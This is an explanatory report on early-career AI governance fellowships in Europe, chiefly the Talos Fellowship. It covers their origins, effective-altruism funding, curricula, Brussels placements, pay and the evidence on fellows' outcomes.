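# Early-career fellowships in European AI governance organisations

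## What these fellowships are and how they began

Early-career fellowships in AI governance are paid, fixed-term programmes for people new to the field. AI governance means the laws, standards, institutions and company practices that steer how firms build AI and people use it, plus the research that informs them. The European programmes include Talos in Brussels, GovAI and Pivotal in London, and ERA in Cambridge. Each takes one group of fellows (a cohort) at a time and supports them for between two and six months. The organisers hope the fellows will stay in the field afterwards.

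### Why Brussels and London

AI policy work in Europe centres on the people who write and enforce the rules, which in Brussels means the institutions of the European Union. The EU's AI Act puts binding duties on companies that develop general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, the kind behind chatbots. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces these duties. It employs more than 125 people, according to the Commission's *European AI Office*. The Commission can evaluate models, demand information from developers and impose sanctions. The office gained its powers over these models on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (2026). Days before enforcement began, the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff, Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement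 starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. Risto Uuk, who heads EU policy at the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from AI, complained in Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* that candidates take other jobs because their applications move so slowly. The Commission also hires only EU citizens. Think tanks such as the Centre for European Policy Studies and The Future Society work on the same laws from outside the EU institutions.

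The British government and its AI Security Institute are based in London. The institute, a research body within the Cabinet Office, tests leading AI models before and after release. It says it has over 100 technical staff and £66 million a year in funding. Non-profits have also clustered in the city, and several share an office, the London Initiative for Safe AI.

### Placements and hosted research

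Talos Network's fellows read and discuss AI policy online for eight weeks and meet for a week in Brussels. Talos then matches those it rates highest with six-month paid jobs in think tanks, governments and international organisations, according to *Support Talos AI policy placements*, its fundraising appeal from November 2025. In October 2025, three fellows joined the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank. One went to its foresight team to work on AI scenarios and two to its advanced-AI team, according to the centre's *Welcoming the October 2025 intake of Talos Fellows*.

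GovAI, ERA and Pivotal keep their fellows in house, and each fellow does a supervised research project. GovAI's *Winter Fellowship 2026* offered three months of this to early-career people and to established professionals new to the field. GovAI also runs a version in Washington, and *DC Winter Fellowship 2027* describes the routine there. Fellows spend two weeks surveying the policy landscape before they settle on a proposal with a supervisor. They then meet the supervisor weekly, attend seminars and share unfinished work with one another. The result might be a journal article, a white paper or an op-ed. Pivotal has asked applicants for a preliminary proposal, which a research manager then helps the fellow revise before finding a suitable mentor.

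Only Talos arranges placements in the strict sense, meaning periods of work inside a separate host organisation. A placed fellow spends half a year with a team that may later have a job to offer, which gives both sides time to judge the fit. People who finish a hosted fellowship have a piece of research and some contacts, but usually still have to find an employer. Some Talos fellows complete the training but never receive a placement.

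### How each programme began

The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) has the longest history. It grew out of a research group that dates from 2016 at Yale and a successor programme that dates from 2017 at Oxford. GovAI says that Allan Dafoe, then an associate professor at Oxford, founded it in 2018, though it has also given 2016 as its founding year, counting the Yale group. It was first based at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which studied large-scale risks to humanity. It left the university in 2021 and announced its relaunch as a non-profit that October. GovAI began as a research group and added its summer and winter fellowships later, to bring new researchers into a field it had helped to start.

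The Cambridge programme began with a broader focus than AI. In 2022 the Cambridge Existential Risks Initiative (CERI) advertised a paid ten-week summer fellowship for aspiring researchers, including undergraduates. Existential risks are those that could destroy humanity or permanently ruin its prospects, and AI is one candidate among several. By 2023 the fellowship had a new name and a new parent organisation, the Existential Risk Alliance (ERA), which told applicants that it was formerly the CERI Fellowship. The scope later narrowed, and in 2025 ERA invited research on risks from frontier AI, the most capable models. By then the programme had added "AI" to its name.

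Talos began as the EU Tech Policy Fellowship, a programme run by the charity Training for Good. Three founders set up Training for Good in 2021 through the charity incubator Charity Entrepreneurship, with a seed grant of $175,000. In its first year it designed and ran six programmes in nine months, on subjects ranging from negotiation to grantmaking, but later dropped them all as less promising than its newer programmes, according to Charity Entrepreneurship's *Training for Good*. Those newer programmes included the EU Tech Policy Fellowship, announced in spring 2022. Its structure resembled that of today's Talos, with a six-week online study group, a week in Brussels, and then a placement of about three months at The Future Society, the Centre for European Policy Studies or a similar host. Fellows on a second track skipped the placement and got a month's stipend and coaching while they applied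 for jobs in the Commission or in party politics.

That first round was open only to EU citizens, which made sense for a programme that hoped to place people in the Commission. Training for Good later advertised for an executive director to lead a planned spin-off, to be called Talos Institute, with the fellowship as its flagship programme from 2024. The organisation was eventually named Talos Network. When it was raising money for 2025, it described itself as the former Training for Good, and the Talos Fellowship as the former EU Tech Policy Fellowship.

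The Swiss Existential Risk Initiative (CHERI) renamed itself Pivotal Research in 2024, and its research fellowship became the Pivotal Research Fellowship. That summer's cohort, the fourth, worked in London for nine weeks on AI safety, AI governance or biosecurity. The organisers said the fellowship had left Switzerland because the Swiss network of people working on catastrophic risks was comparatively small and, in their experience, a seasonal fellowship does little to build a new hub, since the fellows go home. According to a notice from Harvard FAS Career Services, by early 2026 the programme was on its seventh cohort and its subject had become the safety and governance of frontier AI.

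These programmes' histories overlap. CHERI advised Training for Good on its 2022 fellowship, and Tilman Räuker, one of Pivotal's two directors in 2024, had been a research manager at ERA. Some people also go through more than one programme. Catherine Brewer did the Cambridge fellowship when it was still CERI's, then GovAI's, and then joined Open Philanthropy, the foundation that has funded both. Brewer could therefore appear in the alumni figures of two programmes, and the totals don't show how many others do. Adding up the programmes' counts would overstate the number of people they have trained.

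### Who pays, and why they pay for beginners

Much of the funding for these fellowships comes from Coefficient Giving, an American grantmaker called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Its money comes mainly from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, who have given away more than $4 billion with the grantmaker's help. Coefficient Giving has provided most of Talos's budget. Under its old name, it recommended £661,720 for the Cambridge fellowship, on top of support in March 2022, and two grants totalling $286,500 for the Swiss one. It had also given GovAI nearly $3 million by July 2022, according to the EA Forum's *Centre for the Governance of AI*, compared with a little over $770,000 from two smaller funders, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Effective Altruism Funds.

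Among other donors, the Long-Term Future Fund paid for Training for Good's first fellowship, and the Future of Life Institute's *Talos Network* (2026) records a $129,000 grant to Talos that July. The institute therefore has a stake in the remedy for the slow hiring that its own head of EU policy complained about. Talos has been looking for more donors, partly because some public bodies hesitate to take staff whose pay comes from a single American funder.

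Most of these donors have roots in effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to use evidence and careful reasoning to do the most good. Its adherents compare causes before choosing one. Coefficient Giving, for instance, considers how many individuals a problem affects and how deeply, how much money it already attracts, and how much additional money would help. Many people in the movement are also longtermists, who give great weight to the distant future. By this reasoning, reducing even a small chance of an AI catastrophe looks like a very good use of money, since few people are working to prevent one.

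The effective altruism movement supplied applicants as well as funds. Training for Good announced its fellowship on the EA Forum in 2022 and described it as a head start for "EAs" with ambitions in European policy. The link between the movement and the fellowships has probably weakened since. Asya Bergal, a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, thinks many more people came to AI safety through effective altruism before 2023, and that newcomers now tend to encounter the subject directly. Bergal's *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026) also gives the fullest recent explanation of why a funder would spend money on recruits.

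The oldest reason for these fellowships is a shortage of suitable people. Luke Muehlhauser, who led Open Philanthropy's AI governance grantmaking, wrote in *A personal take on longtermist AI governance* (2021) that the team had struggled since about 2015 to find enough good things to fund. The first bottleneck Muehlhauser listed was that very few people shared the funder's outlook, and fewer still had the skills for policy work. A second was that nobody agreed on which policies would help. Training people makes sense given that uncertainty, since a capable official or researcher can be useful whichever policy turns out to be right. The number of people working full-time on AI risk grew from a few dozen in 2017 to over a thousand by 2025, according to *Building the field of AI safety*. The funder still saw a shortage in 2025, when Berger and Oehlsen wrote in *Our Approach to AI Safety and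 Security* of a "severe talent and infrastructure bottleneck" and named early-career fellowships among the remedies.

Bergal also argues that recruiting others can multiply your impact. If you spend some time drawing an equally talented friend into useful work for life, instead of spending that time on the work yourself, you nearly double what you achieve over a career. Bergal says this assumes that your own work would not have been unusually valuable and that people's careers can be steered.

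Bergal supports the second premise with a 2023 survey of 329 people who worked on catastrophic risks or seemed likely to. When asked without prompting for the four biggest influences on their careers, 60% named at least one programme or organisation that Bergal's team was funding. I think that is decent evidence for recruitment in general but thin evidence for these fellowships.

University groups came first, with 25%. The published list includes influences named by as few as 2% of respondents, but none of the four European programmes appears on it. Most answers reflect 2020 to 2022, when Training for Good's fellowship was only starting. Bergal also concedes that the funder ran the survey itself and found some respondents through organisations that do this kind of recruiting, either of which could have inflated the 60%.

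Training for Good argued in 2022 that the money should go to junior people because a graduate choosing a first job is at a turning point, where a small push can change decades of work. It also thought that many good candidates never apply for policy jobs because they lack contacts, confidence or practice at applications, and that a stipend lets people who could not otherwise afford it try the work. Muehlhauser similarly advises individuals to build credibility over many years so that they have influence when the most important decisions about AI arrive. In 2021 Muehlhauser guessed that this "crunch time" would most likely begin between 2025 and 2060.

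The case for junior fellows is weaker if the early end of that range is right, because new graduates need years to reach posts with much influence. Talos has moved some way towards this view. For 2026 it planned a separate programme for people with at least ten years' experience, though it said it did not know whether they would achieve more than junior fellows, or achieve it sooner.

How far the funders' reasoning holds for these four programmes depends on how selective they are, what fellows do, who directs the work, and where fellows go afterwards. A programme that rejects nearly everyone may be choosing people who would have entered the field anyway. After the programme, fellows may move into the AI Office, ministries, think tanks or AI companies, or return to what they were doing before.

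## The Talos Fellowship: training for EU policy work

The spring 2026 round of the Talos Fellowship took about thirteen months, from the opening of applications to the end of the last placements. Talos opened applications on 22 September 2025, chose its fellows in December, taught them online from 28 January to 18 March, and brought them to Brussels from 21 to 27 March. Placements were due to run from April to October. These dates come from Talos Network's call for applicants on the job board EU Bubble Jobs. According to Opportunities for Youth (2024), a website that advertises fellowships, the previous spring's round followed almost the same calendar, with a course from 29 January to 19 March and a summit three days later.

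### The online course

Talos calls the course AI Policy Fundamentals. Fellows complete assigned readings each week and hear from guest speakers. Talos describes the course as eight weeks long, and the dates allow eight weekly sessions, but the call lists only seven topics.

The first week covers how capable AI might become and what could go wrong. Talos tells applicants that expert predictions for advanced AI have shortened "from decades to potentially within this decade", so fellows start from the premise that very powerful systems may arrive soon. They also read about what experts still dispute about AI's future, and the sample reading is a 2025 essay on this by the policy researcher Helen Toner.

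In the second week they compare how the EU, the United States and China regulate AI. Much of the comparison concerns the choice between principles and rules. A principle might require a company to keep its models safe and let it decide how, while a rule might require a particular test before every release. Principles are easier to apply to a technology that changes quickly, but it is harder to prove that a company has broken one. The sample reading, by Schuett and colleagues, is about how regulators of the most advanced models might move from principles to rules.

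The third week covers two older EU laws, the Digital Services Act, which governs how online platforms deal with illegal content, and the Digital Markets Act, which limits how the largest platforms can use their market power. The sample reading for that week is instead about a proposal for a "CERN for AI", a joint research institution modelled on the particle physics laboratory near Geneva. It comes from the Centre for Future Generations, which hosts Talos fellows.

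The course then moves further from regulation. Fellows use the European Commission's AI Continent Action Plan to study Europe's attempts to build its own AI industry and computing infrastructure. They spend one week on geopolitics and national security, including whether export controls work, and another on the influence of international organisations, standard-setting bodies, campaigners and companies. The last listed topic is AI's effect on growth, jobs and economic concentration.

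None of the seven topics is devoted to the AI Act, which is surprising in a programme that aims to supply people to enforce it. The missing eighth week may cover the Act, which certainly comes up in other parts of the course. Still, the outline suggests a broad grounding in the policy debate, and someone who wanted to work on enforcement would have to learn much of the legal detail outside the course.

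The predecessor programme divided its time differently. Training for Good's undated outline, *Curriculum TFG Tech Policy Fellowship*, allows about 60 hours for the reading group and Brussels training together, with 60% for AI governance, 20% for how the EU works and 20% for cybersecurity, which no longer has its own week. The 12 hours on the EU covered its institutions, competition law and writing policy proposals, with the AI Act as a case study in EU lawmaking. Talos now seems to teach more of this practical material in Brussels.

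Israel Mason-Williams took the course in spring 2025 while studying for a PhD. *My Experience as a Talos Fellow* (Mason-Williams, 2025) describes weekly reading, discussion and debate on topics including compute governance (steering AI by controlling the chips that developers need), geopolitics and regulation around the world. Guest speakers included Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, and Lennart Heim of the research organisation RAND. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model around the time the course began, and the fellows debated what it meant for global technology and for how companies finance AI.

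Fellows also write a policy brief, a short paper that explains a problem and recommends what policymakers should do about it. They choose the subject, and the brief comes out at the end of the programme, so fellows with no policy experience leave with at least one publication to show an employer.

### The week in Brussels

For the spring 2026 summit, Talos promised question-and-answer sessions, networking events, role-playing workshops, and talks on how to design, communicate and implement policy. According to Talos Network, past speakers and guests have included policy leads from frontier AI companies, think tank directors, and senior officials from national governments, the Commission and the European Parliament.

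In 2025 Mason-Williams heard from people at the AI Office, the Future of Life Institute and DG Connect, the Commission department responsible for digital policy. The workshops covered the stages of an EU policy, how to pitch a new policy, and strategic communication. The week ended with drinks on the Place du Luxembourg, the square outside the European Parliament where people who work in EU politics gather after hours.

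Talos says participants consistently rate the summit as one of the most valuable parts of the fellowship. This is plausible, since a newcomer can read a Commission action plan anywhere but would struggle to meet this many officials and possible employers in a week. However, the ratings don't show whether these contacts lead to jobs.

The 2023 round had two such weeks, one before the reading and one after it. In the first, Training for Good introduced fellows to Brussels and helped them set goals. In the second, fellows developed a policy proposal from what they had read. Talos now combines the two into one week at the end, which is cheaper and takes less time away from a job or a degree, but means that fellows do most of the reading before they meet the people who use it.

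Mason-Williams's account is warm throughout, as one would expect from an article on the website of the author's own doctoral programme. It also gives an example of a fellow who stayed in research rather than taking a policy job. After the fellowship, Mason-Williams wrote a paper arguing that AI research needs stronger standards if governments are to rely on it, such as registering methods in advance and publishing negative results. The paper went to a workshop at ICML, a major machine learning conference. Mason-Williams also began organising events for Talos's alumni in London.

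### Applying and finding a placement

Applicants for spring 2026 first filled in a form with a CV and short essay answers, which Talos Network expected to take less than an hour. Shortlisted applicants took a written test of about 90 minutes and an automated interview of about 30 minutes. Talos staff then interviewed candidates live, asking general questions and presenting hypothetical situations from tech policy. Talos made its final offers after this interview. Fellows hoping for a placement might then have another interview with a possible host organisation.

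People accept the fellowship before they know whether they will get a placement. In 2023, by contrast, the host organisation joined Training for Good for the interview that decided admission. Talos can now choose people for their general promise without waiting for a host to accept them, but the fellow takes on more of the risk. Someone who needs six months of paid work to change career may find out quite late that no host has taken them.

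Talos used to present the fellowship as a choice between two tracks. Fellows on both took the course and went to the summit, and those on the Placement Track also went to a think tank. In its call for spring 2026, Talos instead describes one fellowship with three parts and says that "many fellows" go on to a placement. The tracks still exist, though. Talos moves Placement Track fellows who fail to secure a placement to the Training Track, so their fellowship ends after the Brussels summit. The call doesn't mention a job-hunting stipend like the one Training for Good used to offer.

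It isn't clear how many fellows get a placement. Conrad mentions 17 existing think tank placements in *Talos Network needs your support in 2025*, when Talos expected to train 35 to 40 fellows over its next two cohorts. That would be enough for nearly everyone if there were 17 placements per cohort, but would leave out more than half of the fellows if the 17 had to cover both cohorts.

Talos doesn't appear to have published how many people apply, either. The only available figure comes from Mason-Williams, who wrote of being chosen "from thousands of applicants" as one of 20 fellows. Even 2,000 applicants would mean an acceptance rate of 1%. But a fellow has no obvious way of knowing the total, and it may include people who started the form but didn't finish it. I would not rely much on this figure until Talos publishes its own.

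The organisers have changed how they describe the applicants they want. In late 2022 Training for Good still had effective altruists in mind, and wanted people with an "ambition for maximal impact" and a commitment to reducing some of the worst risks facing humanity. Three years later Talos asked for a deep interest in AI, clear communication and the stamina to work under pressure in Brussels, and did not mention effective altruism. The new description should attract a wider range of applicants, though Talos may still prefer people who share its concern about advanced AI.

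### Why EU citizenship matters

Only EU citizens with at least a bachelor's degree could join the 2023 round. By 2024, EU citizenship was strongly preferred, with occasional exceptions for people planning policy careers in other influential places, such as Britain or the United States. Talos Network kept this preference in its call for spring 2026, explaining that many of the most important jobs in EU institutions are open only to EU citizens.

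The restriction affects what a fellow can do afterwards more than it affects the fellowship itself. A Canadian with the right to work in Belgium could take the course, attend the summit and spend six months at a Brussels think tank, but could not then move to the AI Office. When Training for Good planned the 2023 round, it named enforcement of the AI Act as one of the main ways its fellows might have an impact. Accepting someone who could never join the office enforcing the Act would have seemed a poor use of a place.

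That argument has weakened as the range of jobs has widened. Talos now says its fellows work at places including Britain's AI Security Institute and the OECD, an international organisation. Think tank careers don't require EU citizenship either. A strong preference with exceptions suits this range of jobs better than a ban would, but it still leaves applicants from outside the EU at a disadvantage.

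Talos also asks applicants to have finished an undergraduate degree, and many fellows have a master's or a PhD. It accepts degrees in any subject but is particularly interested in machine learning and public policy.

### Growth since 2023

Training for Good had supported about 30 fellows by December 2023. As it prepared to spin off Talos, it decided to run two cohorts a year instead of one, and it expected to support more than 30 fellows in 2024. It named Talos after the bronze giant who guarded Europa in Greek myth.

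That forecast was about right. In the appeal for 2025 funding, Conrad, who was Talos's talent lead, reported a total of 66 graduates. The appeal is undated but probably dates from the end of 2024, because Training for Good, by then renamed Talos, made a similar one for the EA Forum's Marginal Funding Week that year. By November 2025 Talos said it was helping about 50 people a year to start careers in AI governance.

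The total for that month is less certain because Talos Network gave two figures. It counted 83 alumni when it calculated that 58 had moved into relevant jobs, but it also described an alumni network of over 100 professionals. The gap is roughly the size of one cohort, so the 83 may exclude fellows who had only begun their placements that October and had not yet had time to find a job.

Conrad's appeal also said that by 2030 Talos aimed to have graduated more than 400 fellows and moved more than 200 of them into AI policy careers. To get from 66 to 400 in six years, it would need about 56 graduates a year, slightly more than its rate in late 2025. Its careers target was more cautious, at half of all graduates, compared with the 70% it later reported for its alumni so far. Talos may have expected that share to fall as it took more people, or it may have chosen a target it was likely to meet.

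When Talos made the appeal, Cillian Crosson, its founder and interim director, was leaving to run Tarbell, a journalism programme that had also come out of Training for Good. Talos was looking for a new chief executive and wanted the money partly to reassure candidates that the organisation would last.

Applications for a further Talos cohort closed on 27 April 2026, a month after the spring summit. Talos doesn't seem to have published how many fellows joined either cohort.

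### The Policy Leaders Programme

In 2026 Talos also began recruiting people much further into their careers. Talos Network had argued beforehand that experienced professionals could go straight into senior jobs or start new organisations, but that changing fields mid-career was hard. Its host organisations had also described a shortage of senior people as a major problem in European AI governance in early conversations.

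Talos had planned the programme for people with at least ten years' experience. When it opened, it had two tracks with different experience requirements, according to Opportunities for Youth's *Top Artificial Intelligence Safety, Governance, Security, and Policy Fellowships Open for Applications* (2026). The Placement Track is for people with at least eight years' experience who want to move into AI governance. They get a twelve-month placement at an organisation working on AI, with base pay of €5,000 a month in Brussels, adjusted for the cost of living elsewhere. The Training Track offers training, coaching and introductions to senior people with at least twelve years' experience who intend to stay in their current roles and bring AI governance into them.

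The first online bootcamp was due to run from 10 September to 22 October 2026, with a session every Thursday. It would take about ten hours a week, or some 70 hours in total, which participants could fit around a full-time job. Talos scheduled the Brussels summit for 3 to 9 October, during the bootcamp, and offered to reimburse the cost of attending. It also offered mentoring and help with the cost of conferences and shared office space.

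There may already be a second round, as the Effective Altruism Opportunities Board's *AI Policy Leaders Programme* gives a deadline of 6 December 2026, long after the first bootcamp began. But the date could equally be 12 June with the day and month swapped, since applications for the first round were open in June.

Talos estimated in November 2025 that a senior placement would cost €50,000, as much as two and a half junior placements. But twelve months' salary at €5,000 a month comes to €60,000 before any employer's costs, so either the estimate was too low or somebody else, perhaps the host, pays part of the salary. At €60,000, a senior fellow would have to achieve as much as three junior fellows to be equally good value.

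That could happen if the senior fellow goes on to lead a team, or reaches an influential post years before a graduate could. But people with a decade of experience already have more ways into the field, and some would have found a job in it without help. The first twelve-month placements can't finish before autumn 2027, so Talos won't know for some time which of these matters more.

### What the fellowship costs and who paid for it in 2026

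Talos Network projected a budget of €2.5 million for 2026. It expected about 80% to come from previous donors and wanted to raise the other €500,000 from a wider group, including €200,000 in the giving season at the end of 2025. It earmarked that €200,000 for placements in European government institutions, which it thought were arguably the least likely to happen without its help.

Talos told donors that €1,000 would send one fellow to the Brussels summit and €20,000 would pay for one six-month junior placement. Even if all 50 fellows in a year attended the summit and took a placement, this would cost €1.05 million, less than half of the budget. The rest has to cover staff, recruitment, the course, the alumni network and the senior programme.

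Dividing the whole budget by 50 fellows gives €50,000 each, which overstates the cost of a junior fellow because the budget also covers senior ones. The full cost of training and placing a junior fellow is probably between €21,000 and €50,000. A figure in that range is a better basis for judging the fellowship's value for money than the €20,000 in the appeal.

Placements have also become more expensive. In 2023 Training for Good expected to pay most fellows between €1,750 and €2,250 a month, so six months at the top of that range would have cost €13,500. Conrad put a placement at $18,000 (roughly €17,000) in late 2024, and a year later it was €20,000. Part of the increase may reflect a change from stipends to employment, which the Future of Life Institute mentions in its description of the fellowship. Better pay makes a placement possible for people without savings, but the same donation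 funds fewer placements.

Talos has found it difficult to broaden its funding. Conrad's appeal on the crowdfunding site Manifund was for most of an annual budget of about $2.9 million, but raised nothing there. Larger donors were more receptive. Open Philanthropy's *Talos Network General Support* records a grant of $662,378 that Talos could use for any part of its work. The effective altruism movement's Infrastructure Fund had supported the 2023 round.

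The July grant from the Future of Life Institute is the clearest sign of new money in 2026 and amounts to about a twentieth of the projected budget. It makes Talos a little less dependent on Coefficient Giving, but the institute is American too, so its money may do little to reassure wary public bodies. Talos also places fellows at the institute.

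## What a placement in a Brussels policy organisation involves

Thomas Van Damme, Zoe Tzifa-Kratira and Jonathan Jacqueminet joined the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank with the equivalent of about 35 full-time staff, as Talos fellows in October 2025. It works on AI, biotechnology, neurotechnology and proposals to cool the climate artificially. Its staff write reports, answer official consultations, brief politicians and run public events. The Centre's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) calls the staff a "back office to policymakers". Fellows do some of this work for four to six months.

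Van Damme joined the foresight team to extend its AI scenarios, detailed accounts of how the technology might develop over the coming years. He had studied international relations and already held several research jobs. At the University of Antwerp he developed an index of how well countries resist misinformation. At the Safe AI Forum he studied existing schemes for inspecting source code as a possible model for verifying what AI developers do. He has also been a maritime archaeologist, according to his staff profile, the Centre for Future Generations' *Thomas Van Damme*. "Early-career" in this programme evidently means new to AI policy, and some fellows have worked for years in other fields.

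The other two joined the advanced AI team. Tzifa-Kratira has a background in machine learning, and her job is to turn technical research on AI safety into recommendations policymakers can act on. This includes mapping stakeholders, or working out who influences a decision and what they want, according to the Centre for Future Generations' staff page *Advanced AI researcher*. When the fellows arrived, the Centre wrote that Jacqueminet came from economics and public policy and would help with both research and outreach.

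Their new team had spent much of 2025 promoting a "CERN for AI", the joint research institution that Talos fellows read about in their course. It published a blueprint in January, discussed the idea at a workshop the same month, and later took it to policymakers in Brussels and an AI exhibition in Washington. The centre credits the blueprint with helping to move the idea to the top of the EU's agenda. Outsiders can't easily judge this claim, because Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, had already raised the idea in 2024. The influence of the scenarios is easier to check, because the centre points to the Commission's 2025 Strategic Foresight Report, which refers to some of the centre's thinking about AI and jobs.

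Staff also meet officials. In 2025 the centre's biotechnology team met the private office of Commissioner Valdis Dombrovskis about a planned EU Biotech Act, and in November the centre responded to the public consultation on the act. The AI team also met policymakers, but the centre doesn't name them or mention whether fellows attended. A fellow who goes to such a meeting sees more of how officials make decisions than one who only drafts the briefing note.

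### One fellow's route to a published report

Fabio Marinello, who joined the Centre for Future Generations with an earlier Talos cohort, has a bachelor's degree in physics and a master's in the physics of complex systems. After a short time in software development, he became increasingly concerned about AI. He spent several months as an independent researcher in technical AI safety, joined the mentored research programme SPAR, and helped teach courses for organisations such as the Center for AI Safety. His interest in policy grew over the same period, and the Talos Fellowship led to his placement on the centre's foresight team, according to the centre's *Fabio Marinello*.

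His work there combines written scenarios with economic models. The centre had published five scenarios in summer 2025. In "Plateau", AI progress slows, and in "Big AI", a few companies dominate. In "Arms Race", the United States and China compete for the lead. In "Diplomacy", governments negotiate limits after a serious incident or strong evidence of danger, and in "Takeoff", AI systems automate their own development. The team had to keep revising the scenarios as the technology changed. It also built models and a dashboard to link them to real-world indicators, according to Manifund's *AI scenarios for EU policymakers*.

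The main result, *AI Preparedness* by Janků, Bogerd and colleagues, came out at the start of April 2026. It proposes twenty policies that they expected to help Europe in all five scenarios. Marinello is the last of the six authors.

For *AI Preparedness*, a team at the Centre for Future Generations began with more than forty candidate policies, many from the centre's own earlier work. One was the "special compute zone", an area where companies could get data centre permits more quickly, which the centre had already proposed to the Commission in a consultation response in July 2025. According to the methods annex, seven members of staff then separately gave each policy one to three points each for urgency, political feasibility and difficulty, and judged how it would perform in each scenario. Each scorer also chose a personal top ten. If at least three scorers saw serious drawbacks to a policy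 in a particular scenario, the team marked it as potentially controversial.

For example, the scorers rated a unified EU capital market as very urgent but politically difficult and hard to carry out, because it would require countries to harmonise their insolvency laws and financial rules. They rated public funding for basic AI safety research as equally urgent but much easier to achieve.

This is a sensible way to collect the opinions of people who work together, but agreement among outside experts would be stronger evidence. The scorers' organisation had already argued publicly for some of the policies, including the CERN for AI. The authors acknowledge that they relied on expert judgment rather than quantitative modelling, so it's unclear how much Marinello's models affected the final choice. They also list different sets of the six most urgent policies in the summary and the conclusion,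 and only the summary includes hiring AI experts into government at close to industry pay.

It was still a substantial publication for a former physicist to have his name on as he tried to establish himself in policy. The Brussels AGI Collective invited David Janků, the lead author, to present it at an evening event with a talk, an on-stage interview and a reception. By then, according to the Collective's *Future-Proofing Europe*, Janků had left the centre for the Arq Foundation. Evenings like this are a large part of how people in Brussels hear about each other's work, and about jobs.

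### Legal and drafting work at other hosts

Talos Network named thirteen host organisations in November 2025, and a fellow's work depends a good deal on the host. The Centre for European Policy Studies covers most areas of EU policy. The Center for Democracy and Technology works on civil liberties online, and the Open Markets Institute works on monopolies. OECD.AI is part of an international organisation. Some hosts, such as the Ada Lovelace Institute in London, are not based in Brussels.

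Kathrin Gardhouse did her placement at The Future Society, where she advised on implementing the AI Act, particularly its rules for general-purpose models. Like Van Damme, she already had professional experience. She had been a data protection officer and a consultant to technology start-ups in Canada, and she also advises Canadian governments on AI regulation through a non-profit, according to LawAI's *Kathrin Gardhouse*.

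The Future Society's publications from 2026 give an idea of what such a team produces. One memo concerns the Code of Practice, which sets out how developers of general-purpose models can comply with the AI Act. The code requires developers of the most advanced models to meet the "state of the art" in safety, and the memo argues that this standard should change as the wider expert community learns more. Another memo sets four conditions for the EU's planned AI "gigafactories", very large computing centres. Staff also wrote about whether the Act can cope with AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. The list in *Research and insights* doesn't identify any of these as fellows' work, but they are close to the subject on which Gardhouse advised.

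Pour Demain, a Swiss think tank that also hosts Talos fellows, focuses more on influencing the rules directly. It tells job applicants that it shapes "concrete policy outcomes, not just reports", and that it contributed substantially to the Code of Practice. It also supports the AI Office's capacity, coordinates other civil society groups and is preparing for an AI summit expected in Switzerland in 2027. Little of this work is publicly credited to individuals. Comments on a draft code, for example, usually carry the organisation's name, so counting papers that name a fellow would miss much of what fellows do at such a host.

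Talos's staff have worked at some of the host organisations. According to Conrad, Francesca Sheeka, Talos's EU tech policy lead in late 2024, had been an AI policy analyst at the OECD and had worked on the Code of Practice at SaferAI. This experience should help Talos match fellows to teams, though the host still interviews them for up to an hour before agreeing to take them.

### Pay and supervision

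Talos pays the fellow, and the host provides the work. Gardhouse, for example, had the title of visiting research fellow at Talos Network while working with The Future Society's team. The Centre for Future Generations instead lists people who joined as fellows under staff titles, such as "foresight analyst".

Placements lasted about three months in 2022. The Talos Institute's *Hiring a CEO and EU Tech Policy Lead* stated that placements would last six months. By 2024 they lasted four to six months, and that range has not changed since.

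The usual stipend in 2023 was between €1,750 and €2,250 a month, and the EU Tech Policy Fellowship offered its summer 2024 cohort €2,000. Talos doesn't seem to have published a newer monthly figure for these junior placements, though its separate *AI Policy Leaders Programme*, for experienced professionals, offers €5,000. Talos budgets €20,000 for a six-month junior placement, or about €3,300 a month, but some of that presumably covers employer's contributions and administration. If these took a quarter of the money, the fellow would earn about €2,500 a month before tax.

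The EU's own traineeships, a traditional way into the Brussels institutions, are the obvious comparison. The Council of the EU, where ministers from the member states meet, runs five-month traineeships that pay €1,538 a month after deductions. Trainees also get a travel allowance and €70 a month for meals, according to FindMyMoney.App's *Council of the European Union Consilium Traineeships 2026/2027*. Talos's 2024 stipend was about 30% higher than the Council's basic grant, although tax may have reduced the difference.

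Talos's pay looks ordinary for a think tank fellowship. In 2026 the European Policy Centre, which also hosts Talos fellows, offered researchers from countries that hope to join the EU €2,500 a month for a three-month stay. Talos fellows straight out of university therefore do fairly well, while someone with Gardhouse's experience may well take a pay cut. Most graduates probably don't choose between Talos and the Council on pay. A Council trainee spends five months inside an EU institution, a placement Talos has so far found difficult to arrange.

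Neither Talos nor the Centre for Future Generations appears to have published rules for how hosts should supervise fellows. GovAI's fellows can expect a weekly meeting with a supervisor about their own project. A placed fellow more often joins a project that somebody else designed, as Van Damme and Marinello did with the scenarios, and learns from the colleagues working on it. The fellow gets useful practice at ordinary think tank work but has less control over the subject. The quality of a placement therefore depends heavily on whether those colleagues have time to read the fellow's drafts.

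### Whether hosts keep their fellows

Conrad told donors in late 2024 that "many placements convert into full-time roles", and that others make fellows strong candidates for jobs elsewhere. Talos says many hosts consider it their best source of full-time staff. Talos has not published how many fellows each host took and how many the host later employed.

Marinello is probably one of those who stayed. The Centre for Future Generations didn't name him among its October 2025 fellows, so he must have started earlier, most likely by that spring. A six-month placement would then have ended by about October. *AI Preparedness* draws on sources consulted as recently as late February 2026, and the centre's staff page describes his modelling work in the present tense. Gardhouse moved on to a summer fellowship on EU law at LawAI, a research institute. The three fellows from October 2025 should have finished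 their placements by about April 2026, but it isn't clear whether the centre then hired any of them. Its staff pages list Van Damme and Tzifa-Kratira without dates, so their titles could come from the placement or from a job that followed.

Talos also argues that placements significantly increase a fellow's chances of getting an influential job in AI policy. They may well, because employers value experience and references. But Talos gives placements to the fellows it rates most highly, who would probably have done better in the job market anyway. Simply comparing fellows who had a placement with those who didn't would therefore exaggerate the benefit.

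Many hosts have taken fellows in every cohort since 2022, which Talos presents as a sign of their trust. Some hosts could also be returning because someone else pays for the junior colleague. If a new fellow arrives every six months, a host can fill the same role indefinitely without creating a job. Nothing suggests that any host does this deliberately, but the incentive exists and is strongest where money is short.

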